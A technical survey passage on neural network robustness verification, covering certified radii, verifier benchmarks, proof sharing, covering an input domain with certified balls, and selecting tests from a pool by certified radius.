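Queries close to the exact radius tend to be the slowest, because the bounds must be almost exact to settle them. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore run several queries at different radii in parallel. They can cancel queries at smaller radii when one ends in a proof, and queries at larger radii when one ends in a counterexample. If the remaining queries run out of time or memory, the certified radius falls short of the exact one.

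### How radii vary across a test set

Most studies of robustness fix one radius, ε, and report the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly at that radius. Bosman and colleagues object that two networks can have the same share at ε even though, on many inputs, one is robust barely beyond ε and the other far beyond it. They instead estimated the radius for each correctly classified input and studied the whole distribution of radii.

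They did this for 12 fully connected networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. For 11 of them, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution in a statistical test, meaning that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This distribution has many small radii and a long tail of large ones, so the average overstates the robustness of a typical input. Most networks trained on deliberately disturbed images did not show this pattern, and convolutional networks generally did not either. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs, complete verification took too long to give dependable distributions.

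Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training and test inputs. This suggests that a sample of radii can describe how robust a network is on other inputs from the same source, though it certifies none of those inputs. They also found that an input with a large radius in one network usually had a large radius in the others. This link was weaker for test inputs than for training inputs, and some inputs had a small radius in one network and a large radius in another. A developer who retrains a network should therefore recompute the radii.

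### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, runs all entrants on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94 per cent). The table gives its results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
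| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every query on VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but left more than a third unsettled on transformers about two thousand times smaller. This is partly because the queries differed. Some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per query. The transformer queries let every pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range, with a limit of 100 seconds. The benchmark's designers had also removed the transformer queries that a simple verifier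 could prove, as they did for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Transformers are also inherently harder to verify because their attention layers contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but this benchmark is a weak check on false proofs because its designers had mostly excluded inputs with known counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues report an experiment, the origin of a new benchmark, that is more useful for anyone who wants to certify a test set. It ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained with a method that makes them easier to certify. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out, and these alone account for about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

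The timeouts also leave it unclear which of two of the networks is more robust. Both classify CIFAR-10 images, but they differ in width. At a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved that the narrower network was correct and robust on 66.04 per cent of the images, against 60.28 per cent for the wider one. But 6.58 per cent of the queries timed out for the narrower network and 14.33 per cent for the wider one, so the true shares could be as high as 72.6 and 74.6 per cent.

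Training for certifiability also lowers accuracy on undisturbed images. At the larger radius of 8/255, the corresponding networks classified only about 57 per cent of these images correctly, and the verifier certified about 35 per cent.

### Sharing the work across a test set

Certifying a test set can take less time with several verifiers than with the same one for every input. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) ran a fast verifier with loose bounds on a set of MNIST images, then ran a slower one with tighter bounds only on the images that the first had failed to certify. This took 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the slow verifier alone. The share of images certified also rose, from 22 to 36 per cent, because the slow verifier failed to finish on some images that the fast one could certify. Attacks on the network showed that no more than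 48 per cent of the images could be robust. Combining verifiers is safe as long as each is sound, because a proof from any one of them is enough. For each input, a tester can keep the largest radius that any of them certifies.

Reusing proofs can also save time. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) uses a proof for one set of inputs to create a template, a set of limits on the neuron outputs at some layer that is enough to guarantee the class. If the limits for a new set of inputs fall inside the template at that layer, the verifier can stop there.

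In the small network, for (1, 1) with r = 0.4, A's score lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and B's between 0 and 0.8. Any scores in those ranges give class A. For (0.8, 1.2) with r = 0.3, A's score lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and B's between 0 and 0.2. These ranges fit inside the template, so the second proof is complete, even though some of the new inputs, such as (0.5, 1.5), lie outside the first square.

Fischer and colleagues tested the idea on an MNIST network with five layers. They made templates from proofs that allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1, then let four neighbouring pixels take any value. The limits for the four-pixel changes fitted inside the template 61 per cent of the time at the first layer and 83 per cent at the fifth, but a match at a later layer saves less because the verifier has already analysed most of the network. The method is also mainly used for many different disturbances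 of a single image, whereas a test set usually needs one ball around each of many images.

BaVerLy, the verifier presented in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, is designed for that case. It runs the network on every test input and records the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on and which are off. It then groups inputs of the same class with similar patterns, because the network performs similar computations on them. BaVerLy computes bounds for each ball separately up to a chosen layer, then checks the whole group at once for any ball that could contain a change of class. If there is none, every ball in the group is certified. Otherwise, the solver identifies a suspect ball, and BaVerLy verifies that ball on its own and continues with the rest. The final answers are as exact as those from verifying each ball separately.

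On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the same balls one at a time. The largest speedup was a factor of 4.1, on an MNIST network with 500 neurons, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. When the 100 images came from several classes, the speedup was between 1.4 and 2.6. The groups contain at most four or eight inputs because larger ones make the bounds too loose.

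BaVerLy was compared with MIPVerify, the older verifier it is built on, and not with the GPU-based verifiers that lead VNN-COMP. The largest network had 7,144 neurons and classified only 48 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. BaVerLy also checks robustness only at a fixed radius. At the best rate above, a query takes about three and a half minutes, so a ten-step binary search on each of 10,000 inputs would take about eight months.

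### When sharing proofs does not pay

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, worked out when templates save time. Suppose that a network has L layers and the templates sit at layer k. Let ρ be the share of queries that match a template, and c the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of normal verification time. If every layer takes equally long, the speedup is

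S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ × (L − k)/L).

For a seven-layer network with templates at layer 3, an 80 per cent match rate and an overhead of 5 per cent, the speedup S is 1.69. If nothing matches, S is 0.95, so the templates slow the verifier down.

Measured results covered a similar range. With templates at fixed layers, one MNIST network had a match rate of 87 per cent and a speedup of 1.91. Another, trained on attacked images without any certification method, had a match rate of 0.5 per cent and a speedup of 0.91. In the worst cases, templates made verification 14 per cent slower.

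Das and colleagues attribute the difference largely to unstable neurons. In a template that contains the limits for several queries, a neuron counts as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. If each query has different unstable neurons, the template soon has so many that its bounds become too loose to prove anything. Their tool, FastCert, tries templates on 200 sample queries per image and uses them only at layers where they seem likely to save time. It was 1.13 times faster on average than fixed templates.

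Even these modest gains came from a favourable setting. Each image produced 75,000 queries, so the work of making a template was spread over many closely related proofs. A test set with one ball per input allows far less reuse of each template.

Test selection makes it even harder to share verification work between inputs. Templates and groups save time when inputs produce similar neuron outputs, but selection methods for coverage or diversity are designed to avoid such inputs. BaVerLy's time per input on MNIST fell by a factor of up to four as the set grew from 10 images to 1,000, partly because a larger set contains more close matches. A small, varied selection would lose much of that benefit. Certifying the whole pool before selecting would keep it, but the tester would spend time on proofs about many inputs that never become tests.

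## Proving a property over a whole input domain from finitely many tests

If the certified balls around a finite set of test inputs together cover an input domain, the property holds on the whole domain. Covering a domain of images usually takes far too many balls, so researchers have looked for domains that fewer or larger pieces can cover.

### The covering argument

Let D be the domain, and let c₁, …, cₙ be test inputs with certified radii r₁, …, rₙ. Suppose that

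- every input in D lies in at least one of the certified balls, and
- the network's output at each centre is the right answer for every input in its ball.

Then the network is right on all of D, because any input x in D lies in a certified ball. The certificate guarantees that the network gives x the same class as the ball's centre. That class is right throughout the ball, so it is right for x. The second condition requires knowledge of the task, because a passed test shows only that the output is right at the centre.

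On the small network, a single test can be enough. Let D be all inputs with x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0.1 and 2, and suppose that A is the correct class for all of them. A verifier can certify a radius of 1 in the maximum norm around the test input (1, 1.05), because x2 and x1 + x2 are both at least 0.05 everywhere in the resulting square, so the network assigns every input there to class A. The square contains D, so this test and the proof together show that the network is correct on all of D.

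This argument cannot cover every domain, however many tests are added. Two certified balls with different classes cannot overlap, because an input in both would have two classes. If D is connected, finitely many balls can therefore cover it only if they all have the same class. For a domain that contains several classes, such as all possible images of handwritten digits, any set of certified balls leaves gaps around the class boundaries. The tester must either accept these gaps or prove a different kind of property, such as a limit on a numerical error.

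### How many balls a cover needs

In the maximum norm, a ball of radius r is a cube with sides of length 2r. Suppose that the domain is the unit cube, in which each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1. The smallest number of balls that covers it is

N = ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This many are enough, because ⌈1/(2r)⌉ intervals of length 2r cover each axis. Fewer will not do. One can place ⌈1/(2r)⌉ evenly spaced points on each axis, from 0 to 1, so that neighbours are more than 2r apart. The resulting grid has N points, and no ball contains two of them.

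| Inputs | Radius | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.1 | about 10^548 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.49 | about 10^236 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | about 10^3,699 |

Better verifiers would not solve this problem. Even at a radius of 0.49, where a ball around a mid-grey image contains almost every shade of every pixel, covering the domain still takes two intervals per pixel, and therefore 2^784 balls.

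Most of the unit cube is visual noise, and the images that a system will meet fill only a tiny part of it. But nobody has a formula for that part, and the proof requires one to know that the balls contain all of it. (Covering a finite pool is much easier, since one can check its members one by one.)

### Grids and Lipschitz constants

Instead of running a verifier at every centre, one can place the centres on a regular grid and get all the radii from a Lipschitz constant. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, apply this to the neighbourhood of a single image. If the grid spacing is τ, every input lies within half a cell diagonal of a grid point. In the maximum norm this distance is τ/2, and in straight-line distance it is √d × τ/2. The class cannot change between a grid point and the inputs nearest to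 it if

half the cell diagonal < margin / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the score of the predicted class and the score of its rival. The right-hand side is a certified radius of the kind described in the previous section, so the grid is a cover by Lipschitz balls.

In the small network, each score changes by at most 2 per unit in the maximum norm, so the margin between two scores changes by at most 4. A single Lipschitz ball at (1, 1) had a radius of 0.5. A grid of 25 points with spacing 0.3 covers the square of radius 0.6 around (1, 1), and every input in the square is within 0.15 of a grid point. Each grid point therefore needs a margin above 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The smallest margin on the grid is 0.8, so running the network 25 times proves a radius of 0.6. For a radius of 0.9, a spacing of 0.09 is enough and requires 441 runs. Branch and bound proved the same radius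 by splitting on one neuron.

For an MNIST image, even three values per pixel give about 10^374 grid points. Wu and colleagues treat the search as a game in which one player picks a group of pixels and the other changes a pixel in that group. A randomised search looks for misclassified images, which give an upper limit on the safe radius, and a systematic search outward from the original image gives a proved lower limit. For one image of a 4, the upper limit was 2.84 in Euclidean distance, more than 200 times the lower limit of 0.012.

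By their main theorem, if every grid point has a large enough margin, the distance to the nearest misclassified grid point exceeds the true safe radius by at most half a cell diagonal. The theorem is of limited use because this condition is easy to meet only where there are no misclassified inputs to find. Margins shrink to zero at a class boundary, and if every grid point exceeded the required margin, the balls around the grid points would cover the neighbourhood, which could then contain only one class.

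The method also needs a valid Lipschitz constant as input. The proof is invalid if the constant is too small, whereas an overestimate only makes the grid finer and the search slower.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, place the points adaptively. Suppose that only one input varies, and let w be the quantity of interest, such as the margin. After running the network at a and b, one knows that w cannot fall below

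(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K × (b − a)/2

between them, where K is a Lipschitz constant. The next run goes where this lower bound is lowest, which replaces one interval by two with higher bounds. The search stops when the lowest value observed and the lowest bound differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

To speed this up, Ruan and colleagues replace K with a running estimate, the steepest slope so far between neighbouring points multiplied by a factor above 1. They argue that the search still converges because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. That is true only in the limit, and a real search stops early. The network with the tent shows how this can fail. When x1 is fixed at 1 and x2 varies from 0.5 to 1, the margin m is 1 at x2 = 0.5 and 2 at x2 = 1. The observed slope is therefore 2, and with a factor of 1.5 the estimate of K is 3. The lower bound is 0.75, and the next run, at x2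 = 0.583, gives m = 1.17. The slopes are still 2, the new lower bound is 0.96, and the lowest value observed is 1. The difference is below 0.05, the tolerance used in the MNIST experiments, so the search stops after three runs and returns class A for the whole interval, even though m is −1.5 at x2 = 0.75.

The steepest true slope is 22. With K = 23, the first lower bound would have been −4.25, and the next run, at x2 = 0.728, would have found class B.

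With several inputs, the searches are nested, so each value of one input requires a complete search over the rest. The running time depends on the number of inputs that vary, not the number of neurons, so the method can handle deep networks if few inputs change. The MNIST experiments used images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and varied only eight pixels. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence stayed between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent whatever values those eight pixels took. If the constant was valid, these bounds are guaranteed over the whole eight-dimensional cube, but only with the other 188 pixels fixed.

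### Tiling camera positions instead of pixels

Yang and Rinard keep the number of tests manageable by covering the possible states of the world instead of the possible images. Their network estimates a camera's position from a 32 × 32 greyscale image, which has 1,024 pixels. Only the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle vary in the simulated scene, so the tests need to cover just two dimensions.

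Their method, Tiler, works as follows:

1. Cut the range of offsets (−40 to 40 units) and angles (−60 to 60 degrees) into small rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, note the lowest and highest right answers. These are simply the edges of the cell.
3. Work out the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take as the camera moves within the cell. These ranges form a box that contains every image the camera could take there.
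4. Use a sound verifier to find the lowest and highest outputs of the network over the box.
5. Compare the two ranges. The error within the cell is at most the larger of (highest output − lowest right answer) and (highest right answer − lowest output).

Suppose a cell contains offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the network's output over the cell's box ranges from 9.8 to 10.4. The error in that cell is then at most 0.4. The error over the whole domain is at most the largest such limit over all cells.

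The proof is valid if the cells cover every state, the ranges of right answers are correct, each box contains every image from its cell, and the output limits are sound. The geometry of the scene determines the right answer for every state, so nobody has to label images or assume that the right answer stays the same within a ball.

The grid had 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. Each cell required four optimisation problems, to find the highest and lowest values of the two outputs. Solving them all took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per problem.

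| | Offset (units) | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08 |
| Proved limit on the error | 12.66 | 7.13 |
| Full range of the quantity | 80 | 120 |

The sampled images show that the largest offset error is at least 9.12 units, and the proof shows that it is at most 12.66. Yang and Rinard suggest reading one unit as about 5 centimetres, so the proved limit is about 63 centimetres. That is large for a lane position, but for 99 per cent of the domain the limit is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. In most of the regions with high limits, the network really is inaccurate.

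Part of the remaining gap comes from the method. Tiler compares the extremes of two ranges, so even a perfect network would get an error limit as wide as the cell. The boxes also contain images that no camera position produces, and the network may be inaccurate on those. Smaller cells reduce both effects but create more problems to solve. Cells that are too large also increase solving time, because more neurons become unstable and each problem gets harder. Of the cell sizes tried, from 0.05 to 0.8, total solving time was lowest at about 0.2.

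Tiler's version for classifiers certifies a cell if all its states have the same correct class and the network's lowest score for that class in the cell exceeds its highest score for any other class. Cells where the correct class changes always fail, so gaps in certification remain at class boundaries.

The approach depends on having few state variables and an exact model of how they produce the input. Adding camera height as a third variable, with 1,000 steps, would increase the running time from 15 hours to about 20 months at the same speed per cell. A system in use would also have to recognise whether the scene model can produce a given new image, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to do this. However, the system can easily check whether an image falls inside one of the boxes, and if it does, the output limits for that box apply.

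### Splitting the domain where it is needed

Equal cells spend as much effort on easy regions as on difficult ones. VeRAPAk, a verification framework from Utah State University, instead starts with the whole domain as one region and splits it only where necessary. It uses an attack, which searches for inputs that violate the property, alongside a verifier. The main loop takes a region from a queue and handles it in one of two ways:

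- If the region contains a known counterexample, VeRAPAk splits it, passes the piece with the counterexample to the verifier and returns the other pieces to the queue.
- If it doesn't, the verifier tries to settle the region. When the result is "unknown", VeRAPAk splits the region, runs the attack on the pieces and puts them back in the queue.

The loop ends when the queue is empty or time runs out. Tests save work because a single failed test shows that a region is not entirely safe, and running the network once is much faster than a proof. The verifier must still check any region where no test failed.

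Suppose the small network has x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 2, and the property is "the class is A". A test at (1.5, −0.5) fails, so the property does not hold on the whole domain. Cutting the domain at x2 = 0.5 gives an upper piece that the verifier can prove safe. Cutting the lower piece at x2 = −0.25 gives one piece that is entirely in class B and another that still contains both classes. After ten cuts, the only undecided region is a strip about 0.003 high, which is 0.1 per cent of the domain.

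That strip contains the class boundary, and a careless program would go on splitting it forever. Davis, Sha and colleagues rule this out for a formal model of the splitting procedure in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (November 2026). They wrote the model in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and proved three properties:

- The procedure terminates. Computer arithmetic has limited precision, so one can halve an interval only so many times. Each region in the model carries a count of its remaining splits, which falls every time.
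- The pieces of a region fill it completely, and their volumes add up to the original volume.
- No two pieces overlap, except along their edges.

A domain guarantee depends most on the proof that the pieces cover the region. If a split left out part of the region, VeRAPAk could finish processing its queue and declare the domain safe even though the missing part contained a counterexample.

The proof guarantees that the program will finish, but not that it will finish within a useful time. For inputs between 0 and 1, the proof allows 149 halvings of each input's range. With 784 inputs, a region could go through 116,816 successive halvings, and the number of pieces can double each time.

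The proofs also leave some of the real program unchecked. Davis and colleagues assume that the external verifiers are sound, and their model uses exact real numbers, while the Python program rounds. For example, the splitting procedure computes the top of one piece and the bottom of the next with different sums. If it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten pieces in standard double-precision arithmetic, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between the two, so this gap is harmless, but the theorem requires the pieces to fill the interval exactly, and they no longer do. To look for more serious differences, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated regions and found no violations, allowing for small rounding errors. These tests are good evidence about the program, but they don't prove that it is correct.

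In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also use attacks to reduce verification work, but they refine a simplified copy of the network instead of splitting the domain. They merge neurons to get a smaller network whose outputs overestimate the original's, so a property proved for the smaller network holds for the original too. An attack on the smaller network often finds a counterexample quickly. If the original network satisfies the property on that input, they undo some of the merging and attack again. They call the verifier only when the attack fails.

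CLEVEREST settled 62 of 90 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks within three hours each, compared with 41 for CEGAR-NN, the tool it is built on. On the properties both tools settled, CLEVEREST took an average of 2,076 seconds and CEGAR-NN took 3,584. CLEVEREST called the verifier about once per property. It needed that call because all 90 properties are true, and failed attacks cannot prove that a property is true, however many are run.

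The improvement came from avoiding verifier errors as well as from speed. On 28 of the properties, the verifier inside CEGAR-NN wrongly declared a simplified network safe. Its developers traced the fault to networks with both very large and very small weights. CLEVEREST avoided these errors because the attack found the counterexamples first. Testing can therefore also prevent false proofs caused by bugs in the verifier, at least when the false claim is easy to refute.

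### Covering every choice of a few pixels

A finite cover can also handle the set of all images that differ from a given one in at most t pixels, where those pixels may take any value. Proving robustness for one particular set of t pixels is often feasible, but there are very many such sets. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four and 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six.

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, build on a simple observation. If the class stays the same however one changes a block of 50 pixels, it also stays the same however one changes any four of them. One proof then covers 230,300 sets of four. The task is to find a small collection of blocks such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block, which mathematicians call a covering design. For seven pixels and t =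 2, the blocks

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

contain all 21 pairs, so seven proofs do the work of 21. For four pixels out of 784, blocks of 50 could reduce the number of proofs from 16 billion to 68,000 at best.

Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. When a fast verifier cannot prove a block, the method covers that block with smaller ones and tries again. If the blocks shrink to t pixels, a complete verifier determines whether the property holds for them, so the final answer is exact.

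The best covering designs exist only for certain numbers of pixels, and 784 isn't one of them. An earlier tool, Calzone, used general-purpose designs that were on average four times larger than the best known lower bound for t = 4 and eight times larger for t = 5. Shapira and colleagues start from an efficient design for more points than the image has pixels and delete the surplus points from every block. Any t remaining pixels shared a block before the deletion, so they still do. In the example above, deleting points 1, 2 and 4 leaves {3,5}, {3,6}, {5,7}, {5,6}, {6,7} and {3,7}, which cover every pair of the remaining four points.

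The CoVerD tool verified robust images 2.8 times faster than Calzone on average when four pixels could change, and 5.1 times faster when five could. It also proved some images robust to any change of six pixels, within 42 minutes. These guarantees cover every input in a very large domain, but each domain surrounds a single image, so a tester has to repeat the verification for each new image.

### Enlarging a certificate with its neighbours

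The fact that overlapping certified balls share a class can also improve the certificate of an individual test. Suppose that the ball around a neighbour x₂, with radius r₂, contains the whole ball around x₁. Then every input within

r′ = r₂ − distance(x₁, x₂)

of x₁ has the same class, so r′ is a valid certified radius for x₁.

In the small network, interval bounds certify a radius of only 0.4 at (1, 0.8) in the maximum norm. Branch and bound certifies every radius below 1 at (1, 1), which is 0.2 away, so every radius below 0.8 is valid at (1, 0.8) without another proof. The exact value there is 0.8. One slow, precise proof can therefore improve the certificates of several nearby tests.

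Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to randomised smoothing in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*. For each image, they search for neighbours with large certified balls. They report larger certified radii for more than 80 per cent of images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an average gain of about 5 per cent. The time per image rose from 0.12 seconds to between 1 and 8 seconds.

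Any gain from a single neighbour must come from sampling, since the radii are estimates based on 1,000 or 1,500 noisy copies. With exact probabilities, moving an input by some distance changes its smoothing radius by at most that distance, so r₂ is at most r₁ plus the distance, and r′ is at most r₁. A search that tries many neighbours and keeps the largest radius will favour those whose samples happen to give large estimates. A tester would therefore have to require higher confidence for each neighbour, which makes the radii smaller again.

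Two other constructions by Cullen and colleagues can in principle produce real gains. One ignores the parts of a ball that lie outside the valid range of pixel values. The other combines the balls of two neighbours on opposite sides of the input. Their surfaces meet in a ring around the input, and increasing the radius further requires more balls to cover the whole ring. In two dimensions the ring is two points, but the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

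## Selecting tests from a pool by certified radius

Covering a whole input domain with certified balls usually takes far too many balls, but a test pool has only finitely many inputs to cover. The most direct way to combine verification with test selection is therefore to certify a radius around every input in the pool and choose the fewest inputs whose certified balls together contain the whole pool. The tester then needs true labels only for the chosen inputs.

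### The smallest set of balls

Let the pool be x₁, …, x_N, with certified radii r₁, …, r_N. The ball around xᵢ covers xⱼ if distance(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ rᵢ. Let sᵢ be 1 if the tester selects xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimise

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N,

subject to the condition that every xⱼ lies in the ball of at least one selected input. A solution always exists, because each input lies in its own ball.

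Take six inputs on the interval from 0 to 1.

| Input | Certified radius | Certified ball | Pool inputs in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10, 0.14 |
| 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.90 |

The greedy procedure, which always takes the ball with the most uncovered inputs, picks 0.14, then 0.55, then 0.90. These three tests cover the whole pool, which no two tests could do. Their balls have a total length of 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.34, so they cover only 34 per cent of the interval. Selecting all six inputs would raise this to 39 per cent.

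This is an instance of set cover, a classical problem that is NP-complete in general. *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* (2022) gives the standard guarantees for the greedy method, and a short argument yields both. Suppose that k balls are enough to cover the pool. At every stage those k balls contain all the inputs still uncovered, so at least one of them contains 1/k or more of these inputs. The greedy choice does at least as well. After t choices, the number of uncovered inputs is therefore at most

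N × (1 − 1/k)^t < N × e^(−t/k),

which is below 1, and hence zero, once t reaches k × ln N. Allowing for rounding, the greedy method needs at most 1 + ln N times the minimum number of tests. For a pool of 10,000 inputs the factor is 10.2, which is a loose limit.

With a fixed budget of b labels, the task is to choose b inputs whose balls together contain as many pool inputs as possible, which is the maximum coverage problem. By the same argument, each greedy choice closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After b choices, less than 1/e of the initial gap is left, so the selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage, the same guarantee as for coverage criteria.

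No published method appears to select tests for a neural network in exactly this way, although every part of the approach is familiar. *Ensembles of Random Sphere Cover Classifiers* (2014) describes classifiers built from the fewest balls that contain all the training examples without mixing classes. The distance to the nearest example of another class sets each radius, so no verifier is involved. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes DeepReduce, which greedily looks for a small subset of a test set that has the same neuron coverage as the whole set. Replacing "neurons activated" with "pool inputs within the certified radius" would turn DeepReduce's first step into the method above.

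The method reduces the number of inputs that need labels, but the verifier must still prove a radius for every input in the pool, including those the selector rejects. For 10,000 images, this could take months with BaVerLy, though it would not take that long on a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### When one label can serve a whole ball

The three tests don't show whether the network is correct on all six pool inputs, because the tester lacks the true labels of 0.10 and 0.20. The network must give both inputs the same class as 0.14, but the tester already knew this, since the selector has to run the network on the whole pool before certifying anything.

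If the true label is constant throughout the ball around 0.14, labelling one input gives the labels of the other two, and the tester can compare them with the recorded predictions. This inference works in any region where the true label is known to be constant, with or without a certificate. The certificate adds information only about inputs that nobody has run, such as 0.12.

The argument depends on label transfer, which means that every input in a selected ball has the same true label as the centre. The covering argument for domains needed the same condition. If it fails, the selection can miss errors. Suppose the true label changes at 0.58. The network passes its test at 0.55 and is wrong at 0.60, but the selector counts 0.60 as covered, so nobody labels it.

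A large certified radius is not evidence that the condition holds. For example, a network that classifies every image as "cat" has an unlimited certified radius. The selector would therefore cover any pool with a single test, and the network would pass if that test were a photograph of a cat.

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, allow the condition to fail sometimes. Their method, ProbCover, chooses which images to label for training, using balls of one fixed radius δ. They call a ball pure if all inputs in it have the centre's true label, and define the purity of δ as the probability that the ball around a random input is pure. Coverage here is the probability that a random input falls in one of the selected balls. They prove that

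error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example. The first term allows every input outside the balls to be wrong. Inside a ball, the classifier errs at x only if a labelled example within δ of x has a different true label, which means that the ball around x is not pure.

The same proof works for a network that has passed all its selected tests, as long as no certified radius exceeds δ, because the network also assigns the centre's class to every input in a certified ball. In the example, if the inputs encountered in use are spread evenly over the interval, coverage is 0.34, so the error bound is 66 per cent even with perfect purity.

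Larger balls raise coverage but lower purity. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) finds a similar effect for certification, where a larger radius lowers the upper limit on the share of inputs that a classifier can classify both correctly and robustly.

The tester cannot get an unbiased estimate of coverage from the pool itself. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) notes that methods like ProbCover use the same data points as ball centres and as the sample for estimating coverage. A complete cover contains 100 per cent of the pool by construction, even if each ball contains only its own centre. The tester needs inputs from outside the pool to estimate how often new inputs fall inside the balls.

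### How far apart real images are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured distances between images with different labels. The table gives the smallest distances in the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, next to the radii that robustness experiments typically use. The training figure for the house numbers leaves out three duplicated or very noisy images.

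| Images | Typical radius | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

At the typical radii, a ball around a test image never contains a training image with a different label. This is encouraging for label transfer, but it covers only collected images, and the ball also contains countless altered versions of the test image.

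However, the balls don't reach images with the same label either. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) compared every two MNIST images of the same digit. For each digit, even the closest two were well over 0.05 apart, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0 per cent of the test images, so Geng and colleagues propose activation patterns as an alternative.

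Better verifiers would not close this gap. In one of their examples, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 can be altered by a distance of 0.2 so that the network classifies it as an 8. The test image is much farther away than that, so no sound verifier could certify a ball around the training image that reaches it.

If every ball contains only its own centre, a set cover of 10,000 images needs all 10,000. With a budget of 200 labels, the greedy method covers 2 per cent of the pool, the same as any other selection of that size. A pool with near-duplicates, such as successive frames from a parked camera, could be an exception, but the next frame falls outside the ball if even one pixel changes by more than the radius.

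Enlarging the balls until they reach other images would not help either. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave each test image the label of its nearest training image in the maximum norm. This label appears to have been wrong for 21 per cent of MNIST images and 82 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. (The column with these numbers is headed "accuracy", but the accompanying discussion describes a high error rate, and the numbers make sense only as errors.) A ball around a CIFAR-10 test image that is just large enough to contain a training image would therefore usually contain one from a different class.

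Certified balls cover more of the input space when a network has few inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the ACAS Xu aircraft network, which has five inputs. In one type of head-on encounter, the balls around three reference points covered 4.23 per cent of the region where the network advises a weak left turn.

### Balls in feature space

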